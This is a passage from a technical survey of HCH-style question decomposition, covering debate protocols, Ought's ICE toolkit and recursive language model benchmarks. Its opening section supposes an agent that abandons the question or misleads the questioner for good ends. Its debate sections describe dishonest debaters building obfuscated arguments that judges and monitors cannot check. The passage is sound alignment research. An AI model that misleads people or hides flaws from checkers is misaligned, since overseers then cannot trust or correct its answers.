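### When helping means not answering

Joe Collman objects that an altruistic H might not answer the question, and this objection applies even if all the safety premises are true. In his more extreme example, someone asks HCH for the capital of France, and H knows that the reply "42" will save the world while any other reply will doom it. An H who is trying to help says "42", so HCH does too.

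Less contrived cases are possible. H has enormous resources inside the tree, and Collman points out that what a person wouldn't do today is a poor guide to what she would do with a trillion dollars. If H knew of something a thousand times more useful to the world than the answer to the question, she might send that instead. She might also mislead the questioner for good ends if there were no time to persuade him honestly.

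One kind of reply to Collman was that people need only a meek research assistant, which does what they ask even when they ask the wrong question, and that they can then use it to design something better. Collman answered that the argument for alignment depends on imitating a human, who would sometimes abandon the task. A designer who wants a meek assistant therefore has to depart from imitation and needs a new argument for alignment.

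The other reply was that H would in practice be an organised process, with contractors, supervisors and discussions of difficult cases, rather than one person working alone. Its members would notice if a model's messages kept tempting people away from their work, and each of them would make few decisions that depend on values. This makes a dramatic departure less likely. But Collman worried that contractors might give plain answers only to avoid losing their place on the project, and that a model trained on their work would then learn from people who hide their aims.

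A tree that departs from its task in this way may still be aimed at what is best for everyone. But a user who relies on its replies must also assume that the base agent sticks to the question.

### How errors grow

The aggregation premise also has to survive ordinary unreliability. Suppose every node fails with probability p, failures are independent, and a single failure anywhere spoils the result. For a tree of N nodes,

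    P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With one failure per 1,000 nodes, this gives:

| Nodes in the tree | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1% |
| 111 | 10.5% |
| 1,111 | 67% |
| 11,111 | over 99.99% |

Each node could fail at most about once in 110,000 calls if the chance of any failure in the 1,111-node tree is to stay below 1 per cent.

This is too pessimistic for most mistakes, because a parent who reads that a flood wall costs £4 will notice the error. It fits better when a node stops trying to help, the case that concerned Christiano, because such a node can make its reply look reasonable.

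### Voting, and copies that fail together

Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which combines agents that are usually right into a group that is right more often. If each agent is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among three is right 90 per cent of the time, and a vote among eleven is right 99 per cent of the time.

Most questions don't have a single correct reply to count votes for, so Christiano has three copies discuss the question and propose one action each. Every copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the program picks at random among those with the most votes. If one copy has gone bad, the other two can outvote it, provided they recognise each other's proposals as good. If copies with good proposals can't agree, and each picks at random from 100 possible actions of which 99 are good, voting leaves the error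 rate at 1 per cent.

In the best case, a group of three fails only when at least two copies fail, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, where p is the chance that a single copy fails. If p is 1 in 1,000, the group's chance of failure is about three in a million, and the chance of a failure somewhere in the tree of 1,111 falls from 67 to 0.33 per cent.

That may still not be enough for repeated training. A single copy failed only 0.1 per cent of the time, so the tree is less reliable than the agent it was built from. If a fast copy inherits the tree's failure rate and becomes the next base agent, the second tree fails 3.6 per cent of the time and the third 99 per cent. With a starting rate of one in 10,000, the first tree fails about once in 30,000 runs, and later trees fail even less often. Reliability improves from one tree to the next only if the first agent's failure rate, p, is below about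 one in 3,300, the point at which 3 × 1,111 × p² equals p. This illustrates Christiano's claim that voting can keep up with amplification if the first agent is reliable enough.

All of these figures depend on independent failures. When a reader objected that nobody can usefully combine three identical agents, Christiano agreed that the method needs independence. Copies of one language model share weights, so they often fail together. Suppose some share of the failures happens to all three voters at once, and the rest are independent:

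| Share of failures common to all three voters | Failures per million votes | Chance of a failure in 1,111 votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.33% |
| 10% | 102 | 11% |
| 50% | 501 | 43% |
| All | 1,000 | 67% |

Even if only a tenth of the failures are shared, those account for nearly all the failures that remain after the vote. Adding voters wouldn't help, because a hundred copies would share the same failures. On questions where each copy is wrong more often than not, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. If each copy is independently wrong 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time.

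Voters all have the same question, so their failures tend to coincide, but voting works best when failures are independent. Shared failures would help across the tree, because if every node failed on the same occasions, the whole tree would fail only as often as one node. But different nodes usually have different questions, so their failures are less likely to coincide.

### Whether hard questions split

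Wentworth's main complaint is about capability. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and argues that anyone who has worked in a company has seen how badly people divide up intellectual work. His post sets out the best-known case against the splitting premise, though he warned that it was deliberately one-sided and harsher than his considered view.

Part of the case comes from the poor results of Ought's Relay experiments. A participant told Wentworth that people spent most of their time catching up on earlier workers' notes and repeated each other's work. Eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem alone. But Relay is a poor test of HCH because it used iteration instead of recursion.

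Everyday business provides more relevant examples. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract but not how to write one, and her lawyer has the opposite problem. Wentworth expects the two of them to write a worse contract than an owner who is also a contract expert would. He says the same of product designers and engineers, and notes that for centuries people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem.

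An engineer in the discussion said that ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with overlapping knowledge of the whole. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing the software, or by learning that the customer's real requirement was slightly different. If a hundred people each had a tenth of the time, nobody would understand enough to notice such solutions.

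Other questions are easy to divide. One defender of HCH gave the example of deciding where to buy a house among hundreds of cities with dozens of neighbourhoods each. Copies of the buyer could each check one feature of one neighbourhood, others could use these reports to judge whole neighbourhoods, and pairwise comparisons could pick a winner. This works because the price of a house in one city doesn't change what to ask about safety in another, whereas in the engineer's case each answer can change all the other questions.

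Wei Dai, although sceptical of HCH, thought that Wentworth had inferred too much from human institutions. People in a company have different interests, and a company has to economise on staff because they are expensive. Neither is true of copies of one person in an unlimited tree. Wei Dai pointed out that nearly all economic theories of why firms and markets are inefficient assume differing interests, and that most of the inefficiency disappears from the models without this assumption. He asked why aligned workers and unlimited free labour would still not be enough.

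Wentworth replied that coordination is hard even among people who want the same thing, because they lack information about each other's work. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who were mostly on the same side, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. A commenter, Ben Pace, supported this with a story from a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted each other but spent hours a week negotiating rules, until they agreed to each pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they incurred. Even though nobody was trying to cheat, the charge saved time because residents could use it to judge how much their actions could harm others.

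Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, saw two further reasons for hope. A company has to train every employee in its procedures, whereas the designer of a tree has to develop a procedure only once because the same model runs at every node. A tree can also become far larger than any company, since two subquestions per node and 100 rounds of amplification correspond to about 2¹⁰⁰ agents. Wentworth found the first reason persuasive. He replied to the second that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, so anyone who hopes the trend reverses at enormous sizes has to argue for it.

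Neither side's evidence settles whether HCH can, in general, rely on splitting questions into smaller ones. Wentworth's examples count most against relying on nodes with very little time or context, and against plans that have to split every question, since one part that can't be split can block the rest. A program for a narrower job needs the premise to hold only for that job.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

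A tree of calls can fail even on a question that divides neatly into subquestions. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments with debate, in which two debaters defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The debaters divide their arguments into smaller and smaller claims, so the judge needs to check only one narrow point. People played every role, and many of the questions were about physics.

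A dishonest debater could often construct an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the flawed step. The simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and gives two reasons:

    There is no prime factor smaller than X.
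    There is no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but can't tell which. If he could always tell which, he could find a factor by trying about a thousand values of X. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because a judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. They found no similar clue in their physics debates.

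Their recipe for these arguments is to look for a subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of five such subclaims is false. The debater can then use the subclaims as premises, and the opponent doesn't know which one to attack.

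An honest argument can look much the same. In two honest examples, Barnes and Christiano had written out around 30 steps and were less than halfway through. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to decide correctly on it, which they thought was probably unreasonable. If 30 independent steps are each 99 per cent certain, the judge can be only 74 per cent confident that all of them are right.

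They concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws, so the argument must be small or robust. Suppose an argument has 1,111 steps and someone checks 50 at random. If one bad step can overturn the conclusion, the check has a 4.5 per cent chance of finding it. If overturning the conclusion takes at least 100 bad steps, the check has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one in a failed argument.

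*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why an AI system can't always write out every step of its reasoning. The system may reach its answer through short reasoning that a person couldn't judge, while the version a person could judge may be too long even for the AI to produce. Exploring only one path through the long version was supposed to solve this problem.

Barnes and Christiano believe that the problem may limit amplification as well as debate. It can arise in a tree even when every node is honest. A node could ask one child whether RSA-2048 has a factor below X and another whether it has one above, and conclude that the number is prime when both report finding nothing. The problem also weakens the safety argument, because checkers who can read every message in a tree may still be unable to find the bad one.

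### What prover–estimator debate claims to fix

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change who has to find the flaw. Their debate has two unequal roles, which they call Alice and Bob:

1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
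4. They continue with that subclaim in the same way, until they reach something a person can judge.

If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins. In the RSA case, he could give each of Alice's two reasons a probability of one half, which is too little to support her conclusion. Alice would have to say which probability is too low, but she knows no more than he does about where the factors are.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees under their assumptions. An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can split her claim into solvable parts in a *stable* way. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even when her argument is obfuscated, without needing much more computation than she does.

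Stability means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the main claim. Suppose a claim needs all of 100 independent subclaims to be true. If each has a probability of 99.9 per cent, the claim has a probability of about 90 per cent, but at 99 per cent each it falls to about 37 per cent. Bob could defeat this argument by being slightly doubtful about every subclaim. A claim that needs only a majority of the 100 to be true would hardly be affected.

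Correct arguments that have no stable version therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. The protocol thus gives up some capability to protect safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an outline of how a developer might argue that a system is safe, lists both stability and the absence of obfuscated arguments among its assumptions.

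The original main theorem defined stability incorrectly, using the probability of each subclaim given other subclaims. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

Barnes praised the technical work when *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol, but the protocol's practical value is still an open question. Its guarantees apply to players who choose their strategies well, and training may not produce such players. The protocol also replaces a tree of cooperating copies with a contest, and this change makes a program less like HCH even as it adds protection.

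Stability can be hard to obtain for the same reason that voting is. One way to make an argument stable is to support each subclaim with several pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post about the 2025 version, points out that this requires independent evidence, though its author says that no expert has checked the post. The judge has no way to verify that the evidence is independent. For example, if ten engineers' reports supporting a flood wall all relied on one faulty river gauge, they would still count as ten votes.

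## Compositional toolkits

A compositional toolkit is software for writing programs that make many calls to a language model. The developer's code determines which calls to make, what text each one receives and what to do with the replies. The toolkit handles common tasks, such as running calls in parallel and recording them.

Ought built a compositional toolkit called the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), which is a Python library. Ought (2022) released it with a tutorial and was already using it to develop Elicit, an assistant that answers questions about academic papers. The tutorial, *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), calls a program that splits up a task a "recipe".

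ICE itself can't be judged as an approximation of HCH because it is a toolkit with no fixed structure, so the five tests apply to one recipe at a time. One recipe in the Primer answers questions recursively, another stages a debate between two agents who both read everything said so far, and a third picks three relevant paragraphs from a paper and answers from those.

### The Primer's recursive recipe

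The recipe appears in a chapter of the Primer, Ought's *Recursive amplification*. Its default question is what effect creatine, a dietary supplement, has on cognition. In outline, the code is:

    subquestions(question):
        text ← model("split into 2–5 stand-alone questions", question)
        return the lines of text

    amplify(question, depth):
        background ← empty list
        if depth > 0:
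            for every s in subquestions(question), all at once:
                add s and amplify(s, depth − 1) to background
        return model

The first function asks the model for two to five subquestions that someone could answer without seeing the original question. The model writes one per line, and the program splits the text at the line breaks. It doesn't check how many subquestions there are or whether each makes sense on its own. For the creatine question, GPT-3 wrote five subquestions: what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, what the benefits of creatine are, and what its side effects are.

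The second function starts with an empty list and checks `depth`. If `depth` is zero, it skips to the last line. Otherwise it gets the subquestions and calls itself on each one, with `depth` reduced by one. Each call receives only its subquestion and the new depth. The program never passes the depth to the model.

In the last line, the model receives the list of subquestions and answers as background information, then the question, with an instruction to use the background where it helps. The list leaves out the work behind those answers. At the bottom of the tree the list is empty, though the prompt still refers to "the background information above". The program also ends every answer at the first double quotation mark, so an answer that quotes someone stops too early.

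Every node above the bottom needs two model calls, one to write subquestions and one to answer. If each question leads to five subquestions, the recipe makes 7 calls at depth 1, 37 at depth 2 and 187 at depth 3.

At depth 0, GPT-3's answer was that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. At depth 1 its answer was that the effect is mixed, and at depth 2 that it is inconclusive. The more cautious answers may well be better, but the Primer prints only one run at each depth and doesn't check them against the research. The recipe has no search tool, so the extra calls could use only what GPT-3 had learned in training.

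One of the five subquestions, "How does creatine affect cognition?", restates the original question. The answer at depth 1 closely resembles the reply the Primer prints for that subquestion, so the other four may have added little. The subquestion is no smaller than its parent, so only the depth limit guarantees that the recipe stops.

Unlike H, a node above the bottom level of this recipe always asks subquestions, and it writes them all before it receives any replies. If a child in the flood-wall example answers that a railway company owns the riverbank, its parent can't then ask what the company would charge for the land.

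The recipe still fits the bounded equation for HCH. Write S(q) for the subquestions that the model produces from q, and A(q, B) for its answer to q given background B. Then the recipe R computes

    R₀(q) = A(q, nothing)
    Rₙ(q) = A(q, every s in S(q) with its answer Rₙ₋₁(s))

This is HCHₙ with a fixed routine, S followed by A, in place of H.

### A person or a model behind the same call

ICE sends every call in the recipe to an agent that the user chooses when she starts the program, and she can change the agent without changing the recipe's code. In *machine* mode it is a model, usually GPT-3. In *human* mode the prompt appears on her screen and she types the reply. In *augmented* mode she also gets the model's reply as a default, which she can accept or replace.

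This makes the substitution test easy to set up, because the person receives exactly the prompt the model would have received. The Primer doesn't report such a comparison.

However, human mode doesn't produce an HCH tree if one person answers every prompt. Stuhlmüller and colleagues remark that ICE's agents have no hidden state, "except for humans". Someone who has just split the creatine question into subquestions remembers it when she reaches "What is cognition?" and may answer with creatine in mind. Giving each prompt to a different person would isolate the nodes from one another, but the base agent would then vary from node to node.

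ICE also records the inputs, output and source code of each asynchronous function in a run. Recipes use this kind of Python function for model calls. Users can browse the calls as a tree, compare all calls to one function in a table, or open a single call and read its prompt, with the inserted text in different colours. They can therefore check isolation by looking for the parent's notes in the child's prompt.

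But a trace doesn't show whether the model used what it received. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes an arrangement that would show this. One call writes out some reasoning, and a second call has to answer from that reasoning, without any other information that would let it solve the task directly. The second call's answer must then depend on the reasoning. In the recursive recipe, the last call receives the question along with the subanswers. GPT-3 can answer the question unaided, as it does at depth 0, so it might ignore the subanswers.

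Visible steps are not always easy to check either. In one of the Primer's recipes, the model estimates the probability that each step of a solution to a school arithmetic problem is right. The solution was correct, but the estimates for its four steps were 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, which multiply to only an 18 per cent chance that the whole solution is right.

### Grading the recipe

With a model answering every call and a depth of at least two, the recursive recipe gets these grades:

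| Feature | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion | Met | Children run the same function as their parent, and only the depth count stops them |
| Context isolation | Met | A prompt contains only the node's question and its own children's answers |
| Pointers | Not met | Nodes exchange only plain text |
| Bandwidth | Not met | A prompt had room for about 2,000 tokens of free text |
| State | Met for weak HCH | No node can change what another reads, and each one ends when it replies |
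| Who answers | Partly met | One model answers every call, but nobody has shown that it replies as a specified person would |

The recipe is closest to weak HCH, since it has every feature that weak HCH requires and none that weak HCH forbids. It lacks pointers, which strong HCH requires but weak HCH does not.

These grades depend on how someone runs the recipe. Its default depth of 1 gives a single layer of helpers, which only partly meets the recursion test. In human mode with one specified person, the grade for who answers rises to "met", but isolation is at best "partly met" because that person remembers earlier prompts.

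Small changes to the code matter just as much. The Primer's first exercise is to show each child the questions above it in the tree. This could help a child interpret an ambiguous question, but it would also give every child part of its parent's context, so the program's isolation rating would drop to "not met".

Two further exercises make the recipe more like HCH. In one, nodes ask their subquestions in sequence, so earlier replies can inform later questions. In the other, the model decides whether to ask or to answer. With both changes, the recipe would work much like the ten-line `answer` program. The Primer also asks how deep the tree would go without a limit. GPT-3 might not stop asking subquestions soon, since it passed the creatine question down almost unchanged.

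General-purpose toolkits leave even more to the developer. Patchwork's *Introduction* describes a language that mixes ordinary code with "think blocks", which are prompts for a model. A think block can run ordinary code that contains more think blocks, so recursion is possible, but a nested block needn't have the same permissions as its parent.

Suppose a developer writes a function called `price_wall` whose think block can't run any code. A flood-wall program that uses it has only one layer of helpers, so it fails the recursion test. If she instead writes a function called `ask` whose think block can run `ask`, the program can pass. Developers can also build either kind of program with LangChain, a Python library that Reppert and colleagues list among the tools for linking model calls, so we learn little about a program's structure from knowing that it uses LangChain.

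### Ought's earlier prototypes

Four years before ICE, Ought had built software with some features of strong HCH, though for people instead of models. Ought (2018) announced two open-source prototypes, Mosaic and Patchwork. Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built Mosaic, the web app from Ought's experiments, with support for pointers. Patchwork is a command-line program unrelated to the language of the same name.

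Ought's code repository summarizes Patchwork as "recursive question-answering with immutable contexts and explicit data store". A context is everything a worker can see at one moment, including her question, her notes and any replies. In a May 2018 talk, Ought explained that when a worker asks a subquestion, the program creates two new contexts: the next version of her own, with a reference to the subquestion added, and a fresh one for whoever answers it. Nothing is overwritten, as the test for state requires.

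The design in the talk also gives each question a budget. The Primer's recipe has only a depth limit, which treats every branch alike.

Ought had also translated parts of Christiano's code for amplification into JavaScript. Workers in that version typed commands to ask, reply, open a pointer, or get a pointer to their current context. Ought later wrote a successor to Patchwork, called Affable, in Haskell.

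The Primer's recursive recipe replaced the people in these prototypes with a model, but it dropped the pointers and the budgets. ICE can still handle long documents by loading a paper as a list of paragraphs and having the developer's code choose which ones go in each prompt. References to the data exist only in that code, so the model can't follow them or pass them on. Recursive language models change this by having the model write the code.

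### Iterated decomposition

Reppert and colleagues used ICE to improve programs that answer questions about research papers. They started with a simple program that Elicit was using at the time, which ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and had a version of GPT-3 answer from the top one. They ran it on papers for which they had the right answers. When it failed, they used the trace to find the faulty step, changed that step and tried again.

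Most of the tasks concerned randomised medical and social trials. The last used QASPER, a set of questions about papers on language processing. Accuracy on papers kept aside for testing was:

| Task | Number of answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Name the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
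| Name the groups in each experiment | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Say how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. A short script that searched for words like "placebo" and "open-label", without any language model, scored 94 per cent on the first task but only 10 per cent on the second. On the second task, the number of correct descriptions rose from 5 to 13.

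Splitting the task accounted for only part of the improvement. On the question of how well participants kept to the treatment, a better way of selecting paragraphs raised accuracy from 53 to 61 per cent, and adding worked examples to the prompt raised it to 70. On QASPER, the same two changes gave 55 and then 69 per cent. In each case, about half the gain came from the examples. Adding a step could also lower accuracy. When the program reviewed its selected paragraphs and discarded those it didn't need, accuracy on the treatment question fell from 61 to 54 per cent.

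The traces helped most on the first task. Reppert and colleagues had given the program two ways to look for a placebo. The first copied how they read a paper, by identifying the groups in the trial and asking whether any looked like a placebo group. The second asked about every paragraph separately and combined the answers. The traces showed that nearly all the improvement came from the second method. Whenever the first method found a likely placebo group, it also concluded that participants might have known which group they were in, and returned "unclear".

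These results are weak evidence about HCH, because people designed the decompositions and the model made only occasional choices. Such programs are fixed pipelines and fail the recursion test, even though they use the same toolkit as the recursive recipe. Reppert and colleagues say that their decompositions helped mainly by making better use of long texts. Their model could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, including its answer. Newer models can read a whole paper at once, so the figures don't measure how much splitting would help now.

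Reppert and colleagues hoped that supervising each step would keep AI systems understandable, and they expected that models would eventually design and debug the decompositions themselves. They also expected that, without better tools, systems trained only on final results would overtake systems built from visible steps.

ICE stayed at an early stage. Its installation page on PyPI, *Interactive Composition Explorer*, labels it "pre-1.0" and warns that its developers may remove functions at any point. When ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, checked the code in May 2025, the latest change was from 7 April. The Primer is unfinished too. Its last chapter proposes a version of the recursive recipe in which every node could also search the web, run code or check an answer, but leaves readers to write it.

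## Recursive language models

In a recursive language model, unlike in an ICE recipe, the model writes the code that splits up the input and calls models on the pieces. Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in a blog post in October 2025 and a paper that December. The paper's first version used one level of subcalls, and the May 2026 revision tested up to three.

The method is meant for very long inputs. GPT-5, for example, can take in 272,000 tokens at once, but its answers get worse well before that limit.

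### How a run works

The program stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session. The root, which is the model at the top of the tree, receives the question and a few facts about the variable, such as its length. It writes code, sees part of what the code prints, and writes more code until it declares an answer. In outline:

    rlm(prompt):
        session ← new Python session that holds prompt and the function rlm
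        notes ← facts about prompt
        repeat:
            code ← model(notes)
            printed ← result of running code in session
            append code and the start of printed to notes
            if session holds a final answer:
                return it

Only the start of any printed text reaches the root's notes, so a command to print the whole input can't fill them up. Because a subcall is an ordinary function, a short loop can send every line of the input to a different call. When subagents are tools, the model has to write out each request separately, so it can make only a few. The code can also build an answer longer than the model could write, and one run returned a list of 10,731 pairs.

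The software offers two kinds of subcall. With `llm_query`, the code sends text to a model and gets text back, and the model that replies has no session and can't make subcalls. With `rlm_query`, the code starts another full run with its own session. The maximum depth determines which of these the root can use:

| Maximum depth | The root's subcalls |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the root can only run code |
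| 1 (the default) | Plain model calls |
| 2 | Plain calls, or full runs that can make plain calls |
| 3 | Plain calls, or full runs that can start further full runs |

In the default setting, then, every subcall is a leaf call. In the GPT-5 experiments the subcalls also went to a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini.

### One run, step by step

In one published run, the input was 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. The question described a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment, and a town's yearly festival named after it. The task was to find who won the beauty pageant at the festival's thirteenth anniversary.

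1. GPT-5 wrote code that searched the documents for words such as "dinengdeng" (a Filipino stew), "Agoo" (a town in the Philippines) and "beauty pageant". The code printed up to five matches for each word, with 400 characters on either side. GPT-5 had read none of the documents yet, so it must have guessed the stew and the town from what it learned in training.
2. One match came from the seventh item in the list. GPT-5 wrote code that sent this text to GPT-5-mini, stored the reply in a variable called `answer6`, and printed it. The reply gave the winner as Maria Dalmacio.
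3. GPT-5 then checked this with two more subcalls. The first asked for the year, the anniversary, the pageant and the winner's full name, and the reply was 2017, yes, Miss Agoo 2017 and Maria Camille Dalmacio. The second received only that line and removed the middle name.
4. GPT-5 returned "Maria Dalmacio", which was correct.

All three subcalls were plain model calls. The run cost about 8 cents, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75 just to read an input of this kind. The check in step 3 was weak because the same model read the same article again.

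### Scores and costs

Zhang and colleagues used four main tasks. CodeQA, from the benchmark LongBench-v2, consists of multiple-choice questions about a code repository. BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions like the one about the festival. In OOLONG, each line of the input is a trivia question, and the model has to judge what type of answer each question needs, such as a location or a number, and compare the totals for each type. In OOLONG-Pairs, the model has to find every pair of users whose questions need certain types of answer, so the work grows with the square of the input's length.

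Each cell gives the score with GPT-5 first and with Qwen3-Coder-480B second:

| Method | Code questions | Research questions | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Input length in tokens* | *23,000 to 4.2 million* | *6 to 11 million* | *131,000* | *32,000* |
| Model alone | 24.0 / 20.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 44.0 / 36.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Repeated summarising | 58.0 / 50.0 | 70.5 / 38.0 | 46.0 / 44.1 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
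| Coding agent OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 / 40.0 | 94.0 / 58.0 | 52.0 / 24.0 | 4.8 / 2.1 |
| Recursive method, depth 0 | 58.0 / 66.0 | 88.0 / 46.0 | 36.0 / 43.5 | 43.9 / 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 / 56.0 | 91.3 / 44.7 | 56.0 / 48.0 | 58.0 / 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 / 54.0 | 92.0 / 68.0 | 56.5 / 26.0 | 65.5 / 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 / 44.0 | 92.0 / 68.7 | 58.0 / 32.0 | 76.0 / 21.1 |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain over the model alone comes from keeping the input outside the model. With GPT-5, the version without subcalls scores 88 on the research questions, and an ordinary coding agent with the input in a file scores 94.

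Subcalls matter more on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on the meaning of nearly every line. Code can't identify which trivia questions ask for a location, so without subcalls the root model has to rely on keywords. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 with the input in a file, scored only 6.5 on OOLONG-Pairs.

With GPT-5 at depth 1, the average cost ranged from 11 cents for a code question to 99 cents for a research question. The typical run cost less than giving GPT-5 the whole input, but a few very long runs raised the average. Qwen3-Coder in particular tended to make far too many subcalls, sometimes thousands for a simple task. Although Zhang and colleagues added a warning about this to its instructions, it still averaged about 500 subcalls in its correct OOLONG runs.

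### The measured effect of depth

GPT-5's four scores average 56.5 without subcalls, 66.8 at depth 1, 70.0 at depth 2 and 71.0 at depth 3. Most of the gain comes from depth 1, which uses only a single layer of helpers. OOLONG-Pairs is the exception. Its score rises by 18 points between depth 1 and depth 3, though that task has only 20 questions.

The same averages for Qwen3-Coder are 43.2, 43.0, 41.8 and 41.5. Scores on individual tasks change much more. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 raises the score on the research questions by 23 points and lowers the score on OOLONG by 22. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder makes many of them, and at greater depth the subcalls also write code and make their own errors.

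The root can choose plain calls throughout, so a run may not reach the maximum depth. These figures therefore measure the effect of allowing a model to recurse more deeply, which isn't quite the same as the effect of a deeper tree.

An independent test found that greater depth made things worse. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran two other models on 20 samples of each task, with one run per sample:

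| Task and method | DeepSeek v3.2 (%) | Kimi K2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact in a long text: model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG, up to 65,536 tokens: model alone | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| Depth 1 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Depth 2 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

On its own, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds on average to find the fact, compared with 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Some runs kept starting new calls to check answers they already had. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) points to a related weakness. The method doesn't derive its stopping rule from the structure of the computation, and the root stops when it decides it has finished.

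Two of Wang's results should be read with caution. DeepSeek scored zero on OOLONG because it wrapped its correct answers in long explanations that the scoring program rejected, so the rise to 42.1 may have little to do with handling long inputs. At depth 2, when asked for "magic numbers" hidden in a text, DeepSeek once gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. Wang treats this as a failure of deep recursion, but the question was about the numbers "for unknown", and "unknown" looks like a blank that nobody filled in.

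### Do subcalls help at all?

The largest of these follow-up studies comes from Apple. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, repeated three of the four tasks with the same two models, at depth 0 and depth 1. They also tested a method of their own, SRLM, which runs the root eight times in parallel. It keeps the runs that gave the most common answer, then picks one that combines high stated confidence with short reasoning. SRLM works with or without subcalls, so there are now three measurements of what one level of subcalls adds:

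| Points gained from subcalls | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues, one run | Alizadeh and colleagues, chosen from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code questions, GPT-5 | +4.0 | −5.7 | −5.2 |
| Code questions, Qwen3-Coder | −10.0 | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Research questions, GPT-5 | +3.3 | −3.7 | −2.2 |
| Research questions, Qwen3-Coder | −1.3 | +0.8 | +9.6 |
| OOLONG, GPT-5 | +20.0 | +2.5 | +4.8 |
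| OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder | +4.5 | +6.6 | +5.9 |

The results on the code and research questions all change sign between the two studies. Qwen3-Coder's 10-point loss on code in the original experiment amounts to only five questions out of 50, which is poor evidence that subcalls harm that model. OOLONG is the only benchmark that shows a gain in every column.

Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 already handles long inputs well enough that subcalls hurt its performance. Another possible reason is that GPT-5's subcalls go to the weaker GPT-5-mini, in which case the losses come from mixing models rather than from recursion. Using GPT-5 at every node could distinguish between the two explanations.

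The study also compared inputs from about a thousand to four million tokens long. On inputs shorter than 131,000 tokens, which fit easily in the model's context, the recursive method often did worse than the model alone. Zhang and colleagues had found that the method did better than GPT-5 alone at every length above about 16,000 tokens, on three tasks that included OOLONG. Alizadeh and colleagues tested a wider range of material, and the method helped less with dialogues and ordinary documents than with code and structured data. But they used OOLONG too, so the choice of tasks may not explain the whole difference.

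Without subcalls, SRLM scored 74.1 on the code questions with GPT-5, compared with 59.5 for a single run with subcalls. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion isn't the main source of the method's success. SRLM's eight runs happen at once, so the comparison is fair in time but not in computation. When the versions with and without subcalls both used eight runs, subcalls still helped Qwen3-Coder on all three tasks.

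### Instructions and training

A root that can make subcalls doesn't necessarily use them well. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems built from linked subproblems. The model solved 38.7 per cent of the problems alone and 50.6 per cent as a recursive language model at depth 1. With detailed instructions on how to split the problems, it solved 65.6 per cent.

The instructions made the root behave much more like H in the multiplication example. They barred it from doing any mathematics itself. One subcall read the whole problem and listed its subproblems. The root then sent each subproblem to a subcall that saw only that subproblem and the earlier results it needed, checked the replies and assembled the answer. On the mathematical problems, GPT-5.2 scored 26.0 alone, 5.6 with subcalls but no instructions, and 32.0 with both. But it scored 37.0 with similar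 instructions and no subcalls, so the instructions seem to have mattered more than the subcalls for mathematics.

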